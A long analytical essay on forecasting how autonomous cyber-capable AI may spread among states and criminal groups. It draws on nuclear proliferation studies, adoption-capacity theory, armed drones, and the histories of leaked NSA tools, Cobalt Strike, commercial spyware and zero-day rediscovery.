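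In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. On this view, a government that can already run reactors is more tempted to build a bomb when a rival appears.

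Miller disagrees in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He argues that people overstate the link between nuclear energy and weapons, partly because a state with a civilian programme is more likely to get caught if it tries to build a bomb. A civilian programme brings both skills and inspectors, so it could make a bomb easier to build and the attempt easier to detect. The dispute is about which effect is larger, and the answer could easily be different for a technology that comes without inspectors.

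### Measuring how close a state is

A state has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear weapon but has not done so. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Sagan asks how quickly a government could build one if it chose to, starting from its present expertise and technology. He considers this question extremely important and poorly understood.

Jo and Gartzke scored each state from 0 to 7, giving one point for each of seven resources, including uranium deposits, metal production and experience with reactors. The score is easy to compute for a hundred countries, but two states that both score 5 could be months or years apart in how soon they could build a weapon. They also assumed that a state never loses a capability, which is doubtful for any skill that depends on a few experts.

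A forecaster still has to combine latency with motive. Coles and colleagues describe an index by Jon Phillips that multiplies them:

potential = capability × motivation × (1 − strength of international controls)

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A state with capability 0.8 and motivation 0.5, facing controls of strength 0.5, scores 0.2. Without the controls, it scores 0.4. A state with no capability scores 0, whatever its motivation.

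For their own model, Coles and colleagues instead added motivation and capability, with weights of three and two. Each is rated from 0 to 2, so a state with the strongest motive and no capability scores 6 out of 10. They reasoned that either one creates some risk, because a motivated state can try to acquire what it lacks. There were too few proliferators to determine the weights from the data. When they asked three specialists to rank thirteen influences on motivation, one put conventional military threats first and another put them tenth.

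### Do the models predict?

Most of these researchers tested whether a variable helps explain past cases, which is much easier than predicting new ones. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, identified five serious problems with the studies. One is that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, yet researchers seldom check whether other plausible dates would change their findings. Kroenig, for example, dates Pakistan's bomb to 1990, when he believes Pakistan assembled a weapon, although Pakistan first tested one in 1998. Montgomery and Sagan also criticised the models for leaving out prestige and bureaucratic power, and for using poor proxies for factors such as the strength of international controls.

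Kroenig's result held when he used alternative dates and when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time. His yes-or-no coding of nuclear help is another difficulty, because it puts Egypt and Israel in the same category. He lists Egypt as a recipient of French help in 1980, but in his case studies he describes it as a country that failed to get nuclear weapons because it couldn't find a substantial supplier.

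In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested 31 proposed causes of nuclear proliferation more rigorously. Solingen and Malnight (2023) describe his methods and respond to his findings in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*.

His extreme-bounds analysis checks whether a result depends on which other covariates are in the model. It re-estimates the effect of one variable, such as rivalry, alongside many combinations of the others. With 31 variables, combining one with every possible set of three others already gives 4,060 models. A variable that has an effect in only some of these models is an unreliable basis for a forecast.

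Cross-validation tests prediction more directly, by fitting the model to part of the data and then predicting the part left out. Random forests build many decision trees that split the data repeatedly, so they can detect combinations of factors that a simple formula would miss. For example, rivalry might matter only in industrialised states.

Bell found that most of the proposed causes were not robust, and that none consistently explained or predicted proliferation. The published models predicted little better than an extremely simple one. This is easy to miss in overall accuracy figures, because predicting "no bomb" for every country-year in Kroenig's data would be right 99.85 per cent of the time. A warning system that caught 90 per cent of acquisitions and raised false alarms in only 5 per cent of other country-years would produce about eight correct warnings and 295 false ones.

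Bell did not conclude that the proposed causes have no effect, since some may work indirectly and others may be badly measured. Threats, for instance, affect decisions only as leaders perceive them. Solingen and Malnight agree, and give trade as another example. South Korea's President Park Chung-hee adopted an outward-looking economic strategy in 1964, when the country still traded very little, so trade figures for that year would miss the political change. Solingen and Malnight think the strength of coalitions that favour economic openness is a better predictor and helps explain why states have given up nuclear weapons since the 1970s. Bell's 31 variables did not include coalition strength, however, so it has not yet been tested in the same way.

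Defenders of forecasting can reasonably reply that a model built to explain proliferation may be the wrong one for judging whether it can be predicted. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) make this distinction in *Predicting Proliferation* and use statistical learning to build a model specifically for prediction. Coles and colleagues tested their own model by "back-casting", entering a country's data for a past year and comparing the output with Singh and Way's classification. Technical and social factors together did better than either alone, which supports using both. But the team also refined the model after such tests, and its experts presumably knew which countries had built the bomb, so success with past cases is a weak guide to how the model would do on new ones.

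Forecasters who don't use a statistical model often rely on unaided judgement. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) found that most official and expert projections had been too pessimistic. With a statistical model, a forecaster at least has to start from the low base rate.

### What carries over to AI

Rivalry is a sensible starting point for ranking states by how likely they are to seek autonomous cyber-capable AI. An ally's protection probably matters less than it does for nuclear weapons, because a promise to retaliate can substitute fairly well for a national arsenal meant for deterrence, but not for a tool used in everyday spying. The nuclear record is almost no use for forecasting what criminal groups will do, because it covers only states, and ransomware gangs are motivated by money.

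The research on outside supply applies better to AI. Selling an ordinary account on an AI service resembles civilian nuclear cooperation, while handing over weights, attack scaffolding and experienced operators resembles sensitive nuclear assistance. Kroenig's cases suggest that transfers of operators deserve particular attention, since experienced people spare the recipient much of the trial and error.

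An open-weight release leaves no non-recipients to compare with, because every actor gets access on the same day. A Cox model can't estimate how much the release raised the hazard, because a covariate that has the same value for everyone cancels out.

The concept of latency also applies to AI if forecasters measure it in time, as Sagan does. It then roughly corresponds to the adoption delay. This delay could change with every model release, so a score might be out of date within months, whereas a nuclear score can stay good for a decade. Adding motive and capability also makes more sense for AI than multiplying them, at least for actors who can buy or download what they lack.

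The rate at which states acquired nuclear weapons should not be used as a base rate for the spread of cyber-capable AI. A bomb needs fissile material, which is scarce and takes large plants to produce, whereas copying a file of model weights costs almost nothing. Nuclear plants are also visible enough to be bombed, as Iraq's Osiraq reactor was by Israel in 1981, while an attack agent on rented servers looks much like any other computing job. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* suggests that AI and similar technologies could spread more easily because they are digital and have civilian uses.

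Even with a better base rate, the hazard ratios would give imprecise forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks a typical state has a 5 per cent chance of acquiring a HACCA next year. For a state that gets direct help from a more advanced one, Kroenig's central ratio of 8.1 implies a 34 per cent chance, but the confidence interval around that ratio allows anything from 11 to 76 per cent. A defender could use that range to decide which states to watch first, but it is probably too wide for setting a date by which to be ready.

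## Comparisons of how militaries and armed groups adopted innovations

The nuclear studies compare many states but cover only one weapon, so they can't show why some military inventions reach dozens of countries within a few years while others stay with one or two navies for decades. To explain that difference, researchers compare several innovations and examine what organisations needed to adopt each one.

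### Cost and organisational change

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out the best-known theory of this kind, adoption-capacity theory, in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. In this theory, once an innovation has visibly worked for someone, two requirements govern how far it spreads. The first, financial intensity, is mainly the cost of each unit, which is lower for technologies with civilian uses. The second, organisational capital, is the ability to change how a force recruits, trains and fights. An actor that tries to adopt the innovation should succeed if it has enough money and organisational capital.

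According to the *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz looks for three signs that an organisation can change: it defines its job broadly, spends a lot on experiments, and is young. He counts a military's age from its country's last change of regime or defeat in a major war. He judges how much change an innovation requires by looking at the organisation that mastered it first.

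The two requirements favour different actors. Horowitz, in *The diffusion of military power*, the dissertation behind the book, argues that high costs help states that are already rich and powerful, while a need for large organisational change can handicap them and help smaller, nimbler rivals. This gives a prediction for each combination:

| Cost | Organisational change | Predicted spread | Horowitz's case |
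|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slow and to very few; the first adopter keeps a long lead | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Limited to those who can pay, so existing powers gain most | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Open to poor actors if they can adapt; old leaders may fall behind | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | Fast and wide; the first adopter's lead is short | None |

His remaining case, the battleship, scores medium on both. So the book has no case for the bottom row, where autonomous cyber-capable AI would belong if it turned out to be cheap and easy to use.

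### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it also had the world's best battleships, and at first it mostly wanted the carrier's planes to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield whose planes attacked targets themselves. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses this history to warn that an inventor can lose its lead to a rival that organises better.

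Aircraft carriers remained hard to copy even after everyone knew how to use them. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. Crews have to launch and recover aircraft while coordinating with the rest of the fleet, and a country can't buy that skill along with the ship. Most countries decided to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles instead, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

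How slow the spread looks depends on how adoption is defined. The Yale reviewer complains that Horowitz requires something close to an American carrier group, which would exclude France even though it operates a somewhat smaller carrier. Forecasters of AI attacks could likewise date a state's adoption of an agent from its first successful break-in or from the end of a year of sustained campaigns, and the two definitions would give very different curves.

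Nuclear weapons cost far more than most states can afford, but even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power, so armed forces need to reorganise less to benefit. The theory predicts that rich states will acquire them, that many others will rely on an ally's arsenal, and that access will widen as nuclear knowledge spreads and costs fall. This fits the large effect of industrial capacity that Singh and Way found.

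North Korea fits the theory less well, since it built a nuclear bomb with one of the world's poorest economies. The Yale reviewer takes this to show that a state that wants a weapon badly enough will get it. The theory doesn't account for how much states want a weapon, so it can't be used to predict which of the states able to adopt one will try. The reviewer's other example compares a Swedish-designed submarine, at about $100 million, with an American fighter jet, at about $85 million. Both make roughly similar demands on an organisation, yet far more states operate fighters.

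The theory also risks being circular. If the main evidence that a military could adapt is that it did, the theory will explain every past case without predicting future ones. Horowitz acknowledges this risk and therefore wants to measure capacity just before an innovation appears. Of his three signs, age is the easiest to measure across many organisations, so his statistical work on armed groups relies heavily on it.

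### The dispute over suicide bombing

Suicide bombing is the case most relevant to criminal groups, because its adopters were not states. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) puts the cost of the hardware for one attack at about $150, so almost any group could afford it. The organisational demands were much greater, because a group had to recruit and train people differently and accept losing a member in every attack.

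Horowitz began with 823 terrorist groups from 1968 to 2006 and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. He used logistic regression to estimate each group's probability of adopting the tactic. For religiously motivated groups, the probability was 50 to 60 per cent in their first five years, 27 per cent by year 15 and 15 per cent by year 22. For other groups, it never exceeded 7.5 per cent in the first five years, and age made no clear difference.

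Contact with experienced groups also made adoption more likely. In the fullest version of the model, a strong link to Al Qaeda multiplied the odds of adoption by about six. Al Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s, but it sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before its first major attack. Hamas members whom Israel deported to Lebanon in 1992 apparently trained with Hezbollah too. *Twenty-first Century Diffusion Patterns*, a thesis on armed groups, likewise traces the tactic's spread up to 2000 through groups with shared social ties.

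Three leading groups from before the 1980s, the PLO, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt suicide terrorism in the short or medium term. FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) compares them to successful businesses stuck in old routines. Of these groups, only Fatah, part of the PLO, ever adopted the tactic, almost two decades after its introduction.

In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli challenged Michael C. Horowitz's statistics, and they defended the challenge in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). Their main complaint was that Horowitz measured a group's age as the years from its founding to 2006, even if the group had collapsed long before. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore counted as 23 years old.

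His percentages for "the first five years" therefore describe groups founded in 2001 or later, and 18 of the 41 adopters in the data appeared after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some of their founders may have wanted to use the tactic from the start, in which case the groups' flexibility had little to do with their adopting it.

The Gillis also objected that Horowitz assumes any group that didn't adopt suicide attacks was unable to. They added a measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per soldier in the enemy's army, because they expected groups to turn to suicide attacks when targets are hard to reach. With this measure included, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that armoured vehicles are a weak indicator of how well a state protects police stations or buses, and that the Gillis' data stop in 2001.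 The Gillis pointed out that about 77 per cent of suicide attacks hit security or political targets, which states usually guard.

Their own measure of incentive is rough, but their criticism of the age variable is convincing. This evidence therefore doesn't justify assuming that young ransomware gangs will adopt AI agents faster than old ones. The evidence that groups learn from direct contact is stronger, although groups that already wanted to use the tactic may have sought out others who could teach them.

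### Drones

Gilli and Gilli accept that organisation limits the spread of some innovations and chose drones as an example. Drones are a useful test case for AI because they range from cheap commercial products to aircraft that few countries can build.

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic data on which countries had acquired drones. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek them. Democracies and autocracies were more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes. Technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated drones, which is consistent with adoption-capacity theory.

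*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) tracks which countries pursued armed drones and which obtained them each year from 1994 to 2019. A country's type of government made no significant difference through 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to get them. The researchers attribute the change to China, which had begun exporting armed drones and made them easier to get, particularly for non-democracies. Countries that seek status were also more likely to pursue armed drones, so security threats don't explain all of the demand.

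The spread of armed drones accelerated abruptly from 2011. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), by the same researchers, reports that only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had them before then. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of the 18 bought from China. The United States exported armed drones to just one country in those years. Chinese exports probably explain much of the acceleration but not all of it, since the seven countries that did not buy from China are still more than twice the number that had armed drones before 2011.

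A model fitted to data from before 2011 would not have predicted the speed of the spread or the kind of country that drove it. AI could also spread in unexpected ways if a new supplier starts selling to customers whom existing suppliers refuse.

Gilli and Gilli doubted that purchases on this scale would amount to drone warfare. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they questioned the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. A country needs an industrial base to design and manufacture an advanced drone, infrastructure to support it, and an organisation able to coordinate it with other forces. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, an extract from the article, they concluded that this supporting system's cost and the experience needed to run it would keep drone strikes from spreading.

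There was good evidence that armed drones were hard to build. Lawfare's *The Foreign Policy Essay* notes that a Russian armed prototype crashed and burned while trying to take off in January 2010, and that France and Italy, unable to build the technology themselves, had to buy unarmed American Reapers. Apart from the United States, only Israel, China and perhaps Iran had produced their own advanced armed drones. But later sales showed that countries could buy armed drones they were unable to build. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) adds that even a well-organised buyer would have trouble, since simple measures such as rifle fire could defeat the drones of the time.

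The prediction about use has been less accurate. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) argued that drones would be useful against armed groups but not decisive between states, because air defences could shoot them down. By late 2020, Turkey, Nigeria, Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan had used armed drones, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Several had used them against armed groups, as predicted. But Turkish drones also helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*.

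Another objection is that the Gillis may underestimate how much damage groups can do with simpler drones, even if they are right about the demands of advanced drone warfare. Ukraine and Hamas have both fought with cheap off-the-shelf drones, which Stacie Pettyjohn of the American think tank CNAS describes as transforming modern warfare. These drones can't do what a Reaper does, but they also don't need its ground stations and support crews.

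### Whether agents replace organisation

In his 2018 article, Horowitz applied adoption-capacity theory to the narrow AI of the time. Training an advanced system takes a great deal of hardware, but running it takes far less, and software is easy to pass on. He expected AI to spread quickly if armed forces could adapt commercial products, and slowly if they had to develop their own. The models that can attack networks are largely the ones that companies sell for writing software, so based on cost alone, the theory suggests they will spread widely.

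Horowitz expected the organisational demands to remain significant. Armed forces would have to recruit and promote people who understood algorithms, and established specialists might resist. The US Air Force, for instance, is dominated by fighter pilots and has been hesitant to invest in drones. An intelligence service run by people who made their careers in manual hacking could similarly be slow to hand operations to an AI agent.

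Adoption-capacity theory compares what an innovation demands with what the adopter already has. A capable cyber agent can reduce the skill an organisation needs, because it can do some of the work that would otherwise require staff. An analysis that treats AI only as equipment that an organisation must learn to use leaves out this effect.

Al Qaeda had to send people to Hezbollah to learn from its members, who carried the know-how in their heads. With AI, much of the know-how is in the model, so anyone who copies the file gets it. Gilli and Gilli argued in 2019 that modern weapons have become so complex that even a state with stolen designs, such as China, struggles to copy them. That argument is weaker for AI, because someone who steals a fighter's plans still has to build the aircraft, while stolen weights are already a finished product. AISI's tests show that an agent can already supply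 a lot of technical skill.

However, a cyber campaign takes more than technical skill. A ransomware gang also has to choose victims that can pay, replace servers that defenders block, negotiate ransoms and launder the money. A spy agency needs analysts who understand the stolen documents and officials who will act on them. People still handled some of this work in the 2025 campaign that Anthropic reported, and the political scientist Max Smeets emphasises how much people and organisation matter in building a military cyber force. If these jobs still need experienced people, cheap AI agents will mainly help actors that already have such people.

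AI agents could replace most of a criminal gang's organisation well before they replace much of an intelligence service's. As with small drones, criminals can settle for a simpler version of the capability. Extortion, for example, does not require analysts to interpret the stolen files if the victim will pay to keep them private.

A rise in the number of attacks is not enough to tell whether new actors are carrying them out. In an invented example, 20 gangs of ten people each run one campaign at a time, with six members doing the technical work and four handling targets, servers and money. If AI agents take over only the technical work, a campaign needs four people, so the same 200 criminals could retrain and run 50 campaigns at once. If agents take over all ten jobs, 30 newcomers working alone could add 30 campaigns to the gangs' 20, also bringing the total to 50. Defenders would see the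 same increase in both cases, but only the second involves spread to new actors.

Researchers could test whether AI agents replace organisation by looking at whether newcomers complete campaigns, that is, collect a ransom or put stolen data to use. An open-weight release offers a good opportunity because experienced gangs and beginners get access on the same day. Researchers could compare how long each takes to complete a first campaign with the new model. If agents replace organisation, the gap between beginners and gangs should shrink as models improve, and groups of one or two people should account for a growing share of completed campaigns. If the remaining jobs still need people, beginners will break into more networks but seldom profit, and established gangs will account for nearly all the growth in completed campaigns.

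Such data would arrive slowly and be hard to interpret. Criminal gangs change their names, so a new name on a ransom note may belong to an old group. Arrests, seized servers and payment records are better evidence of how many people took part, but inexperienced criminals are probably easier to catch, which would exaggerate their share. Researchers could get an earlier indication by giving the same agent to novices and experienced hackers and comparing how far each group gets in a simulated campaign. This would measure the technical gap well, but it would reveal much less about whether a novice can both find a victim who will pay and get away with the money.

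## How cyber capabilities spread before AI agents

States and criminal groups acquired hacking tools from one another long before AI could run them. Counts of military cyber forces, the dates of leaks, sales of commercial tools and studies of software flaws give some idea of how fast these capabilities spread. The times range from weeks to decades, partly because the records cover different stages of the spread.

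### Military cyber forces

In *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces*, Blessing (2020) catalogued the cyber forces of 172 countries from 2000 to 2018. He counted active-duty military organisations with the capability and authority to run network operations for strategic ends, whether for defence, spying or attack. He also recorded each force's position within its military, from a unit inside an existing command to an independent command or service.

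| Year | States with a cyber force | Unit in an existing command | Specialised sub-command | Independent command or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2005 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | 25 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| 2015 | 48 | 26 | 15 | 7 |
| 2018 | 61 | 23 | 21 | 17 |

The first seven states were the United States, Russia, China, Israel, North Korea, Greece and Thailand. Only three more had joined them by 2007, but after that four or five joined every year.

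Forecasts from these counts vary widely with the number of countries assumed ever to want a cyber force. As with the Bass model, this ceiling can't be read from the data. If all 172 countries might eventually create a cyber force, the yearly hazard for those without one was 3.2 per cent in 2007–2010, 3.3 per cent in 2010–2015 and 3.6 per cent in 2015–2018. Such a steady hazard suggests that states hardly influenced each other. If only 80 countries will ever want one, the hazard for the remaining candidates rose from 8 to 10 to 16 per cent over the same periods, which looks like strong imitation. Continuing the latest hazard to 2028 gives about 95 cyber forces in the first case and 77 in the second.

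Kostyuk and Sidorova (2024) applied a survival model, similar to those in the nuclear studies, to governments' adoption of national cybersecurity strategies between 1999 and 2018. They found that international organisations, particularly alliances, were the most likely explanation for the spread. In the nuclear studies, by contrast, having a powerful ally seemed to make a state less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. But allies are much less willing to share cyber tools than strategies. In *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons*, Smeets warns states with new cyber commands not to expect much help from their allies.

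Many military cyber forces do very little that outsiders can see. *Why States Struggle to Develop a Military Cyber-Force*, a 2022 Carnegie Endowment event announcement, notes that dozens of states have cyber commands but only a few carry out the most significant operations. The event was about Max Smeets's 2022 book *No Shortcuts*, which explains the gap by listing what a working force needs: people, exploits (code or techniques that take advantage of software flaws), tools, infrastructure and organisational structure.

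Smeets considers people the most important of the five, including linguists, analysts, strategists, lawyers and office staff as well as hackers. American University's *No Shortcuts*, a review of the book, explains that exploits and tools are useless without these people, and that infrastructure keeps everything ready for an operation. Organisational structure can help by pooling knowledge, or do harm by blurring the line between military work and espionage. Recruiting and training people for a new command takes years, even though a government can announce one in a day.

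In another review, *No shortcuts*, Nakayama (2023) gives the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples of the few states that actively use their cyber forces. Four of those five already had such forces in 2000. Most forces created since then therefore seem to have carried out few known major operations, although some may be good at hiding them.

Even forces that work take a long time to develop. The United States had joint task forces for network operations from 2001, created Cyber Command in 2010 and made it an independent command in 2017. Estonia, with a far smaller military, took nine years to go from a unit under a signals battalion to its own Cyber Command. Blessing treats a force's standing as an imperfect proxy for its resources, so an independent command isn't necessarily capable.

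AI agents would probably help existing but inactive forces first, because these forces already have a budget and legal authority. A forecaster could therefore assume a much shorter adoption delay for the states in Blessing's data than for states starting from nothing. The data would still omit some serious hackers, since Blessing excludes civilian intelligence agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA).

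### Leaked tools

A leak can give many actors access to a tool at once. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, including EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows shares files.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days from the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw | −31 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 0 |
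| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world | 28 |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 74 |

WannaCry encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. NotPetya looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities*, a study of the trade in hacking tools, lists the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck among NotPetya's victims and estimates that recovery from either attack took several months to a year.

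The US and British governments later attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military. Both countries had experienced hackers before the leak, so the 28 days measure how fast an established group can put a new exploit to use, and beginners might have needed longer. The WannaCry attackers also had most of their program ready and needed only to add EternalBlue. The security company Symantec found that they had been using earlier versions that spread with stolen passwords since February 2017.

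The patch was available 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, but many defenders hadn't installed it in time. NotPetya could also collect passwords from an infected computer and use them to reach patched machines on the same network, so a company that had left just one computer unpatched could still suffer badly.

At least one of the NSA tools had spread before the Shadow Brokers leaked them. In *Buckeye* (2019), Symantec reported that a hacking group of that name, which other researchers have linked to China, had used a variant of one tool since at least March 2016, 13 months before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tool after observing an NSA attack. Blessing describes the general risk that other actors can modify a cyberweapon and send it back once an attacker has used it. A forecaster who dated the tools' spread from the leak would have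 been over a year late for at least one capable adopter.

### Spyware and access for sale

A government without skilled hackers can buy hacking tools from companies. Commercial spyware companies sell police and intelligence services, their main customers, software that secretly takes over a phone or computer. In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot (2023) used their inventory for the Carnegie Endowment to find that at least 74 governments had bought spyware or digital forensics technology from companies between 2011 and 2023. Forensics tools extract data from devices that the police already hold, so the number of governments that can break into phones remotely is smaller.

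A single supplier can reach many countries. In 2015, Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto identified 33 likely government users of the German product FinFisher in 32 countries, according to research cited in *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities*. Blessing counted 48 military cyber forces worldwide that year.

*Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* sorts ways to acquire a capability into buying, building and "bridging", in which an actor relies on a partner while developing its own. Buying tools can quickly turn a minor actor into a serious one, but only if the actor also acquires the people and procedures to use them. The United Arab Emirates also acquired people through the company DarkMatter, whose staff included former US intelligence personnel and may have worked at close to the level of the top national agencies. The arrangement resembles the sensitive nuclear assistance that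 Kroenig studied.

*Countering Cyber Proliferation* (2021), from the American think tank the Atlantic Council, calls this market "access as a service" and divides it into five parts: finding flaws and writing exploits, developing malware, running the servers that control it, managing operations, and training and support. A customer can buy whichever parts it lacks. These categories largely match the ones Smeets uses for military forces, so a state can rent much of what it would otherwise spend years building. The state then depends on a seller who can raise the price or cut off support, much as a customer of a hosted AI model depends on its provider.

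Criminals also buy from each other. Some specialise in breaking in and then hand the victim over to another group, often one that deploys ransomware. Google's security company Mandiant saw this arrangement in 9 per cent of its investigations in 2025, up from 4 per cent in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that the first group now often installs the second group's preferred malware during the initial infection. The 22-second figure is evidence of closer cooperation between gangs that already know each other, but it doesn't measure how quickly a newcomer could join.

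### Cobalt Strike

Criminals and spies have also misused tools made for defenders. Companies hire security testers to attack their networks and find weaknesses. Cobalt Strike, released in 2012, is a commercial product for that work. Its main component, BEACON, lets the tester control a computer after breaking in. Attackers obtained pirated copies, and Mandiant has tracked how often it finds BEACON in the intrusions it investigates.

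| Year | Share of Mandiant's investigations with BEACON |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% |
| 2021 | 28% |
| 2022 | 15% |
| 2025 | 2% |

The figures up to 2022 come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2023* (2023), and Help Net Security reports the 2025 figure. BEACON's users included state-backed groups from China, Russia and Iran, criminal gangs, and over 700 clusters of activity that Mandiant had not yet assigned to a known group. Mandiant attributes BEACON's popularity to its availability, ease of use and flexibility. A widely shared tool saves attackers from writing their own and makes them harder to tell apart.

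The fall after 2021 is harder to interpret. Recorded Future's *2022 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2022) found more than 17,000 servers controlling malicious software that year, 30 per cent more than the year before. Cobalt Strike was still the most common malicious software they controlled. The two measures can move in different directions because Mandiant sees only the victims who hire it, while Recorded Future scans the internet for servers, whether or not anyone has used them in a successful attack. The 30 per cent increase covers all the malware Recorded Future tracks, so the number of Cobalt Strike servers may have grown more slowly or fallen.

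Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that by 2025 BEACON had dropped to fourth place after five years as the malware family its investigators saw most often. Defenders had learned to recognise it, and in 2023 Microsoft and Fortra, the owner of Cobalt Strike, obtained a US court order to help them take down servers running pirated copies. Attackers carried on with other tools. A forecaster who tracked only BEACON would have seen a capability spread and then nearly vanish, even though the ability to control a victim's computer was as common as ever.

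This could easily happen with AI agents too. Criminals may switch models or scaffolding every few months, so the number of groups using a particular model could fall while the number using any AI agent rises. Counting actors by what they can do would be better.

### How long flaws stay secret

Many of the most valuable exploits rely on zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. An exploit and its underlying flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

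Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the group's stockpile. At that rate, a state with 100 zero-days would lose about six a year to rediscovery, and some to other causes, such as a rewrite of the vulnerable software.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) got a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They examined more than 4,000 flaws, mostly in browsers and Android, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. Many researchers search that software for rewards, so they often find the same flaws, whereas a private group can look where few others do. The lower figure is probably the better guide to a secret stockpile, but it's still an underestimate, because Ablon and Bogart could only match their flaws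 against public information and would have missed cases where a second intelligence service found the same flaw and kept it secret.

These numbers come from a time when finding flaws required scarce human experts. If thousands of people use similar AI models to search the same software, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so rediscovery should become much more common. Each zero-day would then give its owner an advantage for less time, and more actors would have zero-days at any given time.

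### From patch to attack

Once a developer publishes a patch, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was. Google's threat researchers measure the average time between the patch and the first known exploitation. According to Help Net Security, this average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means the attack came before the patch.

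Averages like this can be negative even when most of the flaws were patched before anyone attacked them. If attackers exploit three flaws 40 days before the patch and seven flaws a week after it, the average is about −7 days. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a larger share of zero-days, rather than attackers exploiting patched flaws sooner. Kutscher notes, for example, that spies have been targeting network equipment that standard security software can't monitor. The measure also leaves out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are the great majority.

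Most of the fall happened without AI agents. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. Even before models such as GLM 5.3 could turn patches into exploits by themselves, defenders had very little time to patch the flaws attackers most wanted.

Help Net Security's account of a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software is a rare count of how many groups adopted an exploit over time. At least two groups exploited the flaw before Microsoft released patches in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards, even though the patches protected customers who installed them.

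### Why a leaked tool decays and a model may not

An exploit becomes less useful as defenders install the patch. Suppose a leaked exploit works on a million computers, and each month their owners patch half of those that are still vulnerable. After a year, about 240 are left. Real patching slows towards the end because some organisations can't update old machines or don't know they have them, but the number of vulnerable computers still falls.

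Now suppose attackers have an AI model that finds new flaws, exposing another 100,000 computers each month, while owners patch at the same rate as before.

| Months | Vulnerable to the leaked exploit | Vulnerable to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 300,000 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 212,500 |
| 12 | 244 | 200,195 |

The number of machines vulnerable to the model settles at 200,000, where patching offsets new discoveries. Faster patching lowers that number, but not to zero. If owners patched three quarters of the vulnerable machines each month instead of half, it would settle at about 133,000.

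Defenders can do more by finding the flaws first. If software developers run the same model on their code and fix nine in ten of the new flaws before attackers can use them, only 10,000 more computers become vulnerable each month, and the level drops to 20,000. A downloaded model also stays the same after its release, while defenders can switch to better ones. An old model might eventually find few flaws that defenders have missed, at least in maintained software. Whether the model becomes less useful to attackers therefore depends mostly on how quickly defenders use AI and how much unmaintained software remains in use.

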